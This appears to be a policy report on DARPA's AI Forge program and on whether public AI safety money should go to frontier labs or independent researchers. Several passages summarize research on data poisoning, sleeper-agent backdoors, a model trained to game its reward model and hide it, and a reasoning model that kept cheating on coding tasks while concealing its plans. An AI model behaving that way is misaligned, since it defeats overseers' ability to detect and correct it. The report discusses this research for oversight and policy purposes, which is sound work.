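One interpretability challenge is telling causes from correlations. Suppose a model labels a vehicle in a drone image as a tank, and a researcher finds that part of the model's internal activity rises whenever tank tracks are visible. The researcher could suppress that activity to check whether it affects the label, then predict how the model will label a tank whose tracks are covered in mud. DARPA wants methods like this to work outside the laboratory, so that operators can predict and audit a model's behavior, including under stress.

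Another challenge is to explain failures that develop over many steps, without seeing inside the model. For example, an AI agent that orders spare parts might wrongly record on day 2 that a supplier sells filters singly, when they come in boxes of 12. On day 19 it orders 100 filters and the depot receives 1,200. Nothing the agent did that day looks wrong. A researcher could correct the note, rerun the agent from day 2 and count how often the mistake recurs. But the agent acts a little differently each time, so every suspected step needs many reruns, and a long job can have hundreds of steps. DARPA is asking for tools that narrow down the cause and keep records good enough to assign responsibility.

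Another challenge is evaluating AI systems that do scientific research. If a system's work in chemistry goes beyond the expertise of the people checking it, they may not be able to tell a discovery from a persuasive error, and an experiment to settle the question could take a year. DARPA suggests combining the judgments of human experts and other AI systems, and testing whether those judges are reliable. For example, a university team might plant mistakes in sound papers and count how many each judge catches. In the program's second cycle, this problem has moved from interpretability to the new assurance group.

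DARPA's control challenges also include some alignment research.

### Overlap with the companies' own research

Frontier labs already work on several of these problems. In 2025 Anthropic published methods for tracing the causal steps inside one of its Claude models, and tested them by altering the model's internal activity. In 2023 OpenAI made an early attempt at automating interpretability, another of DARPA's challenges. It had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons in an older model and scored each one by how well it predicted the neuron's activity.

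The overlap is also clear in research on poisoned training data. DARPA warns that a small number of malicious files can plant a hidden weakness in a model, however much other data the developer uses. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to do this in models of several sizes.

Companies also have commercial reasons to care about these problems. A bank won't keep paying for an agent that makes expensive mistakes weeks into a job. DARPA's claim that industry neglects these problems is therefore too broad, but it is more convincing for military conditions, such as an enemy feeding false data to a model that is learning in the field.

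A better argument for public funding, which DARPA doesn't emphasize, is that a lab has good reasons to study why its own agents fail but much less reason to give its customers a tool for proving that a failure was the lab's fault. It also has much less reason to build tools that work equally well on a rival's model. Universities have no such reason to hold back, unless they depend on the lab for something else.

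### From request for information to subcontract

On June 1, 2026, DARPA issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), and gave universities three weeks to respond. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, authorized by a senior official such as its vice president for research. Individual professors couldn't respond. DARPA asked for the names of relevant faculty, a ranking of the three subjects by interest, and details of any partnerships with defense contractors. It also asked whether the university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being selected.

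DARPA received nearly 130 responses. Asking university administrations instead of individual professors probably helped. By late August, the program's platform listed 129 participating institutions, from MIT and Berkeley to Dakota State University.

DARPA expected to make several awards a year, of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects lasting up to a year. In the first cycle, it capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. That one-year cap is more than the average project in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program received in total.

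The forum's administrator is Riverside Research, a nonprofit that works for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how a university wins an award:

1. Riverside posts the call for proposals to members of the forum.
2. The university submits one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. Riverside sends the abstracts to the AI Forge Governing Council, which chooses the teams that will present at a Pitch Day.
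4. The teams present their projects, preferably in person.
5. The council chooses the winners and gives Riverside the list.
6. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
7. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

Because each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, its own choice can matter as much as the council's. If the deception researchers and the robotics laboratory both want to apply, one of them must wait about six months for the next cycle. If both apply anyway, Riverside considers only the first abstract that meets the rules.

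The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20 percent of their working time on the project. Foreign researchers with work visas can fill other roles after extra paperwork. National laboratories and federally funded research centers can't take part. Companies can join a university's team as partners if Riverside approves. GovSignals' published answers to applicants don't exclude frontier labs from this role, so a frontier lab could in principle be paid to work on a question it helped frame. It is odd to allow this while excluding national laboratories, which have technical expertise and don't sell models.

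Unlike an ordinary DARPA competition, AI Forge sends its call only to forum members, although a university doesn't need an existing federal contract to join, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. Losing teams also have less recourse because they are competing for subcontracts, and GAO generally doesn't hear protests about those.

The first cycle had closed by late August, when the platform showed no active projects. GovSignals said the schedule for the next cycle would appear on October 23. DARPA doesn't appear to have announced any winners, so there are no results yet to judge the program by.

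### What isn't public

The most important unknown is how much authority the companies have. In Marge's slides, DARPA leads the Governing Council with NSF as co-lead, and the frontier companies are labeled a Scientific Advisory Board, separate from a National Security Advisory Board. Advisory board members don't usually vote on awards. But when NSF announced the program, it said that universities, industry and government representatives would together "fund, guide and manage" the projects, which could mean considerably more than giving advice.

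| Subject | What is public | What isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Governing Council | DARPA leads it, with NSF as co-lead | The members' names and whether other agencies have seats |
| Companies' role in selection | They form a Scientific Advisory Board | Whether they vote, score abstracts or attend Pitch Day |
| Participating companies | Eight attended the workshop | Their names and how many have joined the forum |
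| Models and computing power | Projects can request model credits and cloud computing | Which companies supply them, how much and on what terms |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Applicants receive an Opportunity Notice with the award criteria | The notice itself, including any conflict rules |
| First-cycle awards | The $1.5 million cap | The winners, the amounts and the reasons for choosing them |

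GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors but doesn't explain what a sponsor does. One of them is the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also manages the agreements with four frontier labs. If that office has a vote on the council, it will judge proposals for research that looks for faults in products it relies on.

The published answers to applicants cover page limits, visas and travel costs at length but don't mention conflicts of interest. Any rules on conflicts are most likely in the Opportunity Notice. Sensible rules would cover company advisers who comment on proposals, council members who used to work at a lab, and professors with lab funding. NSF's disclosure rules for its grantees may not apply to those professors, because they would work under a subcontract from Riverside.

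The type of agreement DARPA has with Riverside is also unclear. The rules for applicants refer to a FAR clause on protecting contract information, which suggests a procurement contract, although an other transaction agreement could include the same clause. Under a procurement contract, DARPA would have had to consider Riverside's own conflicts of interest. Riverside also sells technology to the agencies it serves. In August, Riverside Research (2026) announced that it would add a startup's AI navigation software to its products. That deal has no apparent connection to AI Forge. Riverside doesn't choose the AI Forge winners, but it does approve their industry partners.

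### Influence over the questions

When a company helps write the questions, the usual worry is biased ground rules. With AI Forge, the evidence for this is mixed.

Some of the challenges assume claims that a skeptical researcher might want to test. DARPA's challenge on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use, is based on the assumption that the operational benefits "outweigh the risks". The researchers' task is to make continual learning secure. A team that doubted it could be made secure enough for combat would have trouble fitting its proposal to that challenge. But military officials want adaptable systems at least as much as the companies do, so the assumption may well have come from the officials.

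The companies also accepted the challenge of finding a reliable way to trace an agent's failure without the developer's help. Such a method could hurt them, because it would let customers, regulators and courts assign blame more easily. If the companies had controlled the agenda, they would probably have left this challenge out or limited it to methods that need their cooperation.

The questions that didn't make the list would be better evidence. Eight companies and more than fifteen agencies had to reach a consensus, which is most easily done by dropping whatever somebody strongly dislikes. None of the 15 challenges is about checking whether developers' published safety claims are accurate. Nobody may have proposed this, or DARPA may have thought it too far from basic research. Outsiders can't tell why it is missing without a record of the rejected ideas.

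### What companies can see

DARPA told universities in the request for information that it would share their responses with "subject matter experts and national security representatives from frontier AI companies" once those companies joined the forum. Universities consented to this by responding.

The responses contain less than a research proposal would. They describe a university's faculty, equipment and past work, and DARPA warned respondents to leave out confidential business information that they weren't authorized to share. A company could still learn which little-known departments have good interpretability researchers and try to hire them. Marge's slides list a "talent pool" among the things that participants in AI Forge exchange, so recruitment seems to be one of the program's aims. That is a drawback for universities that already struggle to keep their researchers.

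Sharing the five-page abstracts would be more serious, because they contain the research ideas. GovSignals says the abstracts go from Riverside to the council and doesn't mention the companies. If company advisers read them, a lab could see a promising detection method months before anyone publishes it. Researchers might also censor themselves. If a professor plans to show that one company's agents hide their mistakes and expects its staff to read the proposal, she may choose a vaguer title or a different company.

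### Models and computing power

In the first cycle, teams estimate how much computing power or model credit they need but leave computing costs out of the main budget, so someone else has to provide the computing. Marge's slides list "frontier model credits" and computing power among the program's resources. The companies are the obvious source of the credits, though the government could buy them.

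A team studying the agent that ordered too many filters may need only credits, since it just has to run the agent many times and record what happens. The developer could still disrupt the study by replacing the model halfway through, or by enforcing terms of service that forbid attempts to provoke failures. A professor who hopes for more credits in the next cycle also has a reason to soften criticism of the developer.

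Ordinary credits wouldn't be enough in the tank example, because the researcher has to alter the model's internal activity. She could rent processors and study an open model, but then the program wouldn't be giving her the access to frontier models that is supposed to distinguish it. If a company instead let her experiment on its own model's internals, she would learn much more but also depend much more heavily on that company.

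### Who does the work and who owns it

AI Forge has safeguards against company control. University researchers run the experiments and analyze the data. Government agencies lead the council that selects the projects, and no company can cancel a project by withdrawing a grant. Most teams will probably include nobody from a frontier lab.

The licensing rules are an even better protection. DARPA told universities not to respond if they were unwilling to share their intellectual property, and it preferred open-source licenses. The program now encourages teams to use Apache 2.0, under which anyone may use, change and sell the software. Contributors also license any of their patents that their code would otherwise infringe, while the MIT license doesn't expressly cover patent rights. Teams can use another equally permissive license if the government approves.

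Under an ordinary federal award, a university could patent a detection method and license it exclusively to one lab. Apache 2.0 would let a competing lab, a nonprofit tester or a critic of the program use the same code. They could also rerun the experiments to check whether the researchers had favored any company.

Because the license is permissive, companies can still build the code into their products and keep their improvements secret. A team may also build on older software that isn't open, as long as it discloses this, and the new code might be useless to anyone without the old. Marge's slides also mention "early software releases", apparently as a benefit for the companies. Early access to a monitoring tool would do little harm, but a company that received a new benchmark two months before everyone else could train its next model on similar questions.

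### "Help shape the verification infrastructure"

To attract frontier companies, DARPA tells them on the program's website that AI Forge will let them build "national security credibility" and "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". This infrastructure presumably means the tests, monitoring tools and records that officials will use to decide whether a model is fit for a mission. DARPA is therefore offering the companies influence over how their products will be judged.

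There are good practical reasons for some of this. A monitor has to work with the logs that a company's agents produce, and the company's engineers know what those are. Manufacturers in many industries sit on the committees that write technical standards. A safety test is useful only if developers run it, and companies are more likely to use a tool they helped design. DARPA also wants companies to adopt and invest in the results.

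Letting the companies decide what counts as passing would be harder to justify. One robustness challenge is to create benchmarks credible enough to support "high-stakes certification and deployment decisions". Suppose a university team builds one for agents that handle classified files. Company engineers could usefully point out that a task is impossible or that the scoring software has a bug. If they also argued that an agent should pass if it leaks a file in fewer than one run in a thousand, they would be choosing the standard for their own products. The acceptable rate depends on what is in the files, which the agency knows and the companies generally don't.

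The promise of credibility is also a problem. A company can join the forum, donate some credits and advertise its role in a national security program without any evidence that its models are safer. A procurement official might give that role more weight than it deserves, especially if her own agency is a sponsor.

DARPA wrote this pitch to recruit companies, so it may exaggerate what they will get. In practice, they might only answer technical questions and attend demonstrations. That would be a small concession in exchange for access to their models, but no one outside the forum can confirm it unless DARPA publishes the companies' rights and the conflict-of-interest rules.

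## Whether public money for safety research should go to frontier labs

AI Forge pays universities and gives companies a say in the questions. An agency could also pay a frontier lab to do the research itself. The case for this has four premises:

1. Researchers need deep access to a frontier model to answer some important safety questions.
2. Only the labs can give them that access.
3. The labs would do too little of this research without public money.
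4. The research is worth more than the bias that comes from paying a company to study its own product.

All four have to hold for the project in question, so the argument can succeed for one study and fail for another at the same company.

### The hidden-objective audit

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on how much access an auditor needs. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated system that scored its answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because documents in its training data claimed that the scoring system favored chocolate. The researchers also trained it not to admit doing this when asked.

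Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three teams could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the think tank FAI, point out that most outside auditors have only this kind of access.

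This is good evidence that access helps, but only one team worked without it. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also contained documents describing the errors that the model exploited, and auditors would rarely have such a clue in practice.

The audit is much stronger evidence that researchers need access than that labs should be paid to do the research. The three teams succeeded because of their access, without inside knowledge of how the objective got there, so a university group with the same access might have done as well. Academics can also plant an objective in an open model and practice on that. They need a lab's help to find out whether a closed frontier model has picked up an objective that nobody planted.

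### Paying for access and paying for research

Only the developer of a closed model can lawfully give outsiders access to it. But an agency can buy that access without hiring the developer to do the research. It may not even have to pay, since developers already let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models voluntarily.

Paying AI companies for access can make outside research more independent, because free access can come with conditions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic partnerships with AI companies typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. An agency that pays for access can refuse to give the company that veto, and it has a remedy if the company breaks the terms.

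Access isn't enough for experiments that require changing how a frontier model is trained. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a reasoning model it was training often cheated on coding tasks and wrote down its plans to cheat in its reasoning. When the researchers penalized it for writing such plans, it kept cheating but stopped revealing them. Outsiders could have proposed this experiment and analyzed the records, but a lab is unlikely to let them change how it trains a frontier model.

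### What public money does to private spending

Economists call a subsidy "additional" if it pays for research that would not have happened without it. If a lab had already planned a study, a federal award for it adds no research and "crowds out" the lab's own spending, and the lab can spend the money it saved on its next product. A subsidy can also "crowd in" private money by making further research worthwhile for the company.

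Some of the best evidence that public research funding increases private research spending, an effect called crowding in, comes from defense. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015. They relied on changes in national defense budgets, because simply comparing firms that did and didn't receive public money could be misleading. Governments may favor industries that are already thriving or try to rescue those in trouble. Defense budgets, however, depend on things like wars and elections. When a budget rises, aerospace gets a lot more research money and textiles get little extra, for reasons unrelated to either industry's prospects.

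In the international data, an industry that received 10 percent more public research money spent about 5 percent more of its own the following year. For individual French firms, the corresponding increase in their own spending was about 1.2 percent. At average spending levels, each €1 of public money led a French firm to spend another €0.85 of its own.

Moretti and colleagues suggest three explanations. Public money may pay for equipment and training that a firm can reuse in private projects, it may help firms that have trouble raising money, or one firm's discoveries may help others in the same industry. A frontier lab already has the equipment, and a company with tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue can usually finance a safety study. A lab's discoveries could still help other labs, but only if it publishes them.

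Public money is more likely to crowd out private research when specialists are scarce. In the defense data, employment of research staff generally rose more than pay, which suggests that firms could find more people to hire. AI safety is a much smaller field, with roughly 600 people in full-time technical work by McAleese's count. A lab that won a large award might fill the new jobs by hiring from universities, in which case total safety research would hardly change.

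The French estimate also gives absurd results for a frontier lab. It is an elasticity of 0.119, meaning that private spending rises by 0.119 percent when public money rises by 1 percent. To convert this into money, one multiplies by the ratio of private to public spending:

extra private spending per public €1 = 0.119 × (private spending ÷ public spending)

The ratio behind the €0.85 figure is about 7. If a lab spends $10 billion a year of its own money on research and receives $100 million from the government, the ratio is 100, so each extra public dollar should lead the lab to spend about $12 more. A company seems unlikely to react so strongly to a sum worth 1 percent of its research budget.

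In some of the estimates, French firms above the median size for their industry crowded in more private money than smaller firms did, which favors funding large companies. But the estimates were too imprecise to support a definite conclusion, and a French firm of above-median size can still be tiny compared with Google.

### Small firms and the Energy Department

Evidence from small businesses suggests the opposite. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied a Department of Energy program that gives research grants to companies with fewer than 500 employees. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office set the cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff were usually very similar, so later differences between them were probably due to the grant.

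A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, according to *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the study. The money apparently helped because it paid for prototypes that showed investors the technology worked. The grant had a stronger effect on firms that were short of money, and a second grant of up to $1 million achieved much less. In a later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) found that the effect on patents shrank by 20 percent with each previous award a firm had won.

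A frontier lab doesn't need a small grant to convince investors that its technology works. Howell notes that if a firm pays for research out of its own resources, a grant shouldn't change how much it invests. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, her NBER summary of this work and a later study of Air Force grants, reports that awards seem to crowd out private investment at the larger firms that win many of them. Those firms were far smaller than a frontier lab, so the evidence is indirect, but it gives little reason to expect a general subsidy to make a lab do more research.

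### Changing what a lab studies

The best answer to the evidence on crowding out is that an agency may not care whether a lab's total research spending rises. It could pay for a study that the lab has no commercial reason to do, such as testing whether a monitor built for the lab's own model also works on a rival's. Even if the lab cut another project to free up the staff, the public would gain a safety study and lose, perhaps, a minor improvement to a chatbot.

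If an agency wants its money to add to a lab's safety research, it has to specify the project closely. Otherwise the lab can propose something it was going to do anyway. But close specification has drawbacks. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of Air Force research competition that ran at the same time. When firms could suggest their own ideas, winning led to more commercial innovation and more military use of the technology. When the Air Force specified what it wanted, winning had no positive effect on new technology and made firms more likely to keep depending on the program. These outcomes matter less for a safety study, which can be valuable without leading to a product. Still, an agency that writes a narrow specification to avoid funding work the lab already planned may also rule out the lab's best idea.

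The agency also has to consider what else the money could fund. Suppose it can award $5 million to either a lab or a university. If the lab would have done 80 percent of its proposed research anyway, the award adds $1 million worth of work. If the university would have done only 20 percent of its project anyway, the same award adds $4 million worth. The lab's research would then have to be four times as valuable per dollar to justify choosing the lab. It might be if the experiment requires retraining a frontier model, but probably not if an open model would do.

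Moving federal safety money from universities to labs could also make university research less open. Howell and four coauthors followed researchers at 22 universities whose federal funding had fallen. According to the NBER summary, the researchers published less and were twice as likely to become inventors on a patent, partly because private funders had replaced the government. Those funders more often commercialized the results themselves.

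### Bias in results

The largest body of evidence on company-sponsored research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device makers with other studies. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
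|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favored the sponsor | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favored the sponsor | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favored the sponsor | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not rated in the summary |

If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 percent of the sponsored ones did. The data on harms, which would be the closest parallel to AI safety, are too limited to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

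The usual checks on research methods didn't explain this pattern. Industry-sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments about as carefully as other studies did, and they were better at "blinding", or concealing who received which treatment. The bias may come from choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, which would produce favorable results without any distortion.

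Later evidence from the most-cited clinical trials suggests that having another funder may reduce bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry favored the company's treatment, compared with 80 percent of those that also had other funding. But the difference could reflect which treatments companies choose to fund alone.

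In medicine, the company was usually the sponsor, while under a federal award to a frontier lab, the government would be the sponsor and the lab would do the work. The agency could therefore require the lab to write a plan in advance and publish every result, which a company paying its own staff can avoid. But the lab would still own the product under study, so the main source of bias would remain.

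The bias could be larger or smaller in AI safety research than in drug trials. AI safety research has fewer settled methods, so a lab has more freedom to choose a test likely to give a favorable result. But outsiders can rerun a simple test on a commercial chatbot in an afternoon, while repeating a drug trial takes years. They can't rerun a study of an unreleased model's internals, and that is the kind of work for which a lab has the strongest claim to funding.

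Nobody appears to have measured the effect for AI safety research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, suggests that future work compare how papers with and without industry authors present their findings. Some evidence also favors the companies. Papers with industry authors used to document their methods less thoroughly than academic papers, but this began to change in 2018, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Good documentation makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't prevent researchers from choosing easy questions.

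### Bias in questions

A company can influence a field by deciding what people study, even if it doesn't distort any results. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025 from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-risk problems in deployed products, such as persuasion, medical errors or made-up facts.

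The universities did only slightly better, at 6 percent, so company ownership can't explain most of the neglect. Academics may avoid these subjects because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. An agency that mainly wants alignment research may even see the companies' priorities as a strength, but those priorities are also a reason to look elsewhere for studies of harm to ordinary users.

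Developers also leave gaps in what they report about their own models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found weak reporting in areas where bad results could damage a company's reputation or attract regulators. Developers reported almost nothing about effects on the environment, privacy and labor. The study also attributes the gaps to a lack of good tests and of staff to run them, so a gap does not always mean concealment.

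Research on social media may show where AI research is heading, since scientists who study social media have long depended on companies for data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from leading journals in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. In 49 percent of the articles, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20 percent of the 295 articles disclosed a tie. Articles with ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work.

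The topics are consistent with companies steering attention from their products to their users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove this happened. Companies may have more useful data on some subjects. The 49 percent also includes people who once wrote a paper with a company employee, which is a much weaker tie than a salary. Strauss and colleagues see a similar emphasis in AI companies' occasional risk disclosures, which focus on malicious users and largely ignore harm from normal commercial use.

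Company-funded work can also shape what other researchers consider important. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It found that industry-funded papers increasingly cited each other rather than papers without industry funding. If an agency judges applicants by their citations, it may unintentionally favor the subjects that companies already support.

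Readers often can't correct for this because disclosure is patchy. When *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* appeared, the code of ethics of the main association for language-technology research didn't require a conflict-of-interest statement. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article on AI policy in which five of the seventeen authors, including a Meta vice president, didn't disclose their industry positions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple partial remedy by putting an asterisk next to every reference that an AI company published or most of whose authors work for one.

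Public funding can reduce bias in which questions a frontier lab studies if the funding agency chooses the questions. It does much less to reduce bias in the results, because the lab still runs the experiments. If the agency lets the lab propose the topic, the research may have both kinds of bias.

### The labs' record

Frontier labs have published a good deal of research that makes their own technology look bad, so they don't suppress all bad news. In 2024, Anthropic described "sleeper agent" models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. OpenAI's experiment on cheating showed that an obvious way to correct a model can teach it to hide what it is doing.

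This record is evidence of good faith, but it has limits. Anthropic planted the bad behavior in the sleeper agents, so the study provided little evidence about whether customers could trust the models the company was selling. A lab can also benefit from a reputation for candor. Above all, outsiders can't compare what a lab published with what it decided not to publish.

Labs can also do work that others can't afford or don't have the models for. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that carry out alignment experiments. A developer can run many such agents on its newest models long before outsiders have access to those models. But Anthropic sells AI agents, so it was studying a skill it would like its products to have. Before relying on a study like this, an agency should find out who chose the tasks and who graded the answers.

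Outsiders have shown they can test part of this themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), commercial AI agents tried to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the original authors judged the results. The agents managed all the engineering, but the judges rejected both of the agents' papers. Both ran over the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, where the original had 15. The agents also behaved better than some people expected, because they dropped their initial marketable claims when the evidence didn't support them. A company might have chosen to emphasize either the agents' successes or their failures, and the outside researchers had less reason to leave one out.

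Two papers are far too few to establish how well AI agents do research. The outside researchers also couldn't test which changes to training would make the models more honest, as a lab could have.

The government is not a neutral party. Dillingham and colleagues worry that a lab could build a hidden loyalty to the executive branch into its models, because the executive branch buys them and can punish the company. They note that the official bodies able to look for such a loyalty all belong to the executive branch, so they want Congress to set up its own evaluator. Federal research money would give officials another way to pressure a lab. The sums are probably too small to matter much to a company with billions in revenue, but they would matter a great deal to a nonprofit or a university group.

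### Which projects qualify

The argument for paying labs is strongest when an experiment has to be done inside the lab and the lab has little commercial reason to do it. The table applies these two conditions to five kinds of project.

| Project | Does it need a lab? | Would the lab do it anyway? | Who should get the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model with and without a suspected cause of deception | Yes, to run the training | Perhaps not, if the results would mostly help others | The lab for the training, outsiders for the analysis |
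| Search a closed model for hidden objectives | Yes, for access | Probably, but it might not publish the results | The lab for access, outsiders for the search |
| Build a tool that can inspect any developer's model | Only for the final tests | Probably not | Universities and nonprofits |
| Make a commercial chatbot better at refusing dangerous requests | Yes | Yes, because customers and regulators care | Nobody, since the lab can pay for it |
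| Decide whether a model is safe enough for an agency to use | Yes, for access and technical facts | Yes, but with a stake in the answer | An independent evaluator |

The comparison of two training runs is the most convincing case for a direct award. Suppose the extra training costs $3 million and the lab has already declined to pay for it. A federal award could cover it, with outside researchers helping to design the experiment and receiving all the data. The lab's employees could explain odd results but wouldn't decide on their own which results to report.

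The lab's claim that it wouldn't otherwise do the work is the hardest to check, because only the lab knows its plans. To support the claim, it could show the agency an internal budget in which it had rejected the project, or agree to pay its own staff while the government paid only for the outsiders and the additional computing. A lab that wanted the results for its products would probably accept less public money.

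The decision is harder when a lab refuses outsiders access but offers to do the whole study itself for a fee. If the question is urgent and cannot be studied on an open model, a biased study may be better than none, particularly if it could reveal a danger that the lab would then have to report. But an agency that accepts such terms once gives every lab a reason to refuse access the next time. For an agency as small as CAISI, a single large study could also use up the money it needs to check the lab's results.

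## Ways to keep federally funded safety research independent

People with a stake in a safety study can influence it by paying for it, choosing its question, controlling access to the model or deciding what gets published. Different people can hold these four powers. A professor with a federal grant may choose her own question and publish whatever she finds, but she needs the developer's permission to study the internals of a closed model. A lab's own scientist has that access but may need a manager's approval to publish. Replacing a lab's money with public money therefore removes only some of the lab's influence.

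| | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, a British research fund | Governments, labs and philanthropies | Researchers, within the fund's priorities | Labs, for closed models | Depends on the funding agreement |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | Federal agencies and corporate donors | Researchers, though some donors limit the subject | Agencies and donors, each for what they supply | Researchers |
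| METR's team inside Anthropic | METR, which raises money from donors | METR | Anthropic | METR, with limited redactions |
| Auditors under the White House accord of September 2026 | Apparently the company under audit | The accord sets the subject; the company and auditor settle the details | The company | No clear rule |

### Pooling the money

One way to weaken a funder's influence is to pool money from many sources and have somebody else distribute it. The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, does this through the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend and on controlling them when they don't. The fund has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropies and Canadian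 and Australian government bodies also support it.

Applicants to the first round began with a short outline. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, institute staff judged each outline on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the final versions. Separating the roles makes sense because a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal will want it to win. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

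Some of the grants went to people outside computer science, such as economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. A Stanford group is trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Neither project clearly needs access to the internals of a closed frontier model. Researchers who do need it would still have to persuade a lab to provide it, no matter how many funders contributed to their grant.

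OpenAI says that its money doesn't influence which projects the institute selects. This is plausible for the first round, because the institute had planned to decide in November 2025, and the British government announced OpenAI's contribution the following February, on the same day as the winners, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But the guidance, which predates OpenAI's involvement, allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decision. Anthropic was a funder from the start, so it could have scored proposals to study its own models, though it isn't public whether it did.

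Two of the fund's advisers have ties to AI organizations. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter on the advisory board. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Both are obvious choices as advisers, and there is no sign that either influenced an award. But the application guidance has no conflict-of-interest rules for advisers or panelists, whereas NSF's rules would flag a reviewer's seat on an applicant's board.

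In February, the government expected a second round to open in the summer. The fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and describes a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely", without giving a reason, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A university group can't hire staff on multi-year contracts if it's relying on a round that may not happen, so a fund like this needs a steady income as well as a fair selection process.

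### What an American fund would need in law

A federal agency needs authority from Congress to collect money from AI companies and hand it out. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, officials must normally deposit money they receive in the Treasury, and they can't spend it without that authority. Congress has made some exceptions. NSF can accept donations for its general purposes, and the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, can accept gifts that support its work. In 2022, Congress also created a nonprofit, the Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation, to raise private money for the Energy Department's mission.

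These laws allow a pooled fund but don't do enough to keep donors out of its decisions. A law for an American version of the Alignment Project should bar donors from scoring proposals or reading them before the awards. It should also let the agency spend the money over several years and require it to publish each donor's contribution.

It is harder to stop a donor from threatening to end its funding. Congress could require donors to pledge money for five years at a time, or charge frontier labs a fee instead of asking for gifts. A lab that disliked last year's results couldn't withhold the fee. But the fee would in effect be a tax on a few companies, and they would lobby over its size.

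CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends dividing the costs by purpose. Only money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while the labs could pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because a lab gains little by paying for computers that also test its rivals but could gain a lot by helping to define a passing score. The same division would also suit AI Forge.

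### Public computing and donated models

Researchers can submit short proposals to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot for time on government-funded supercomputers or commercial cloud services, and can also get datasets and models through it. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations. The first call asked for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so safety research has been eligible from the beginning.

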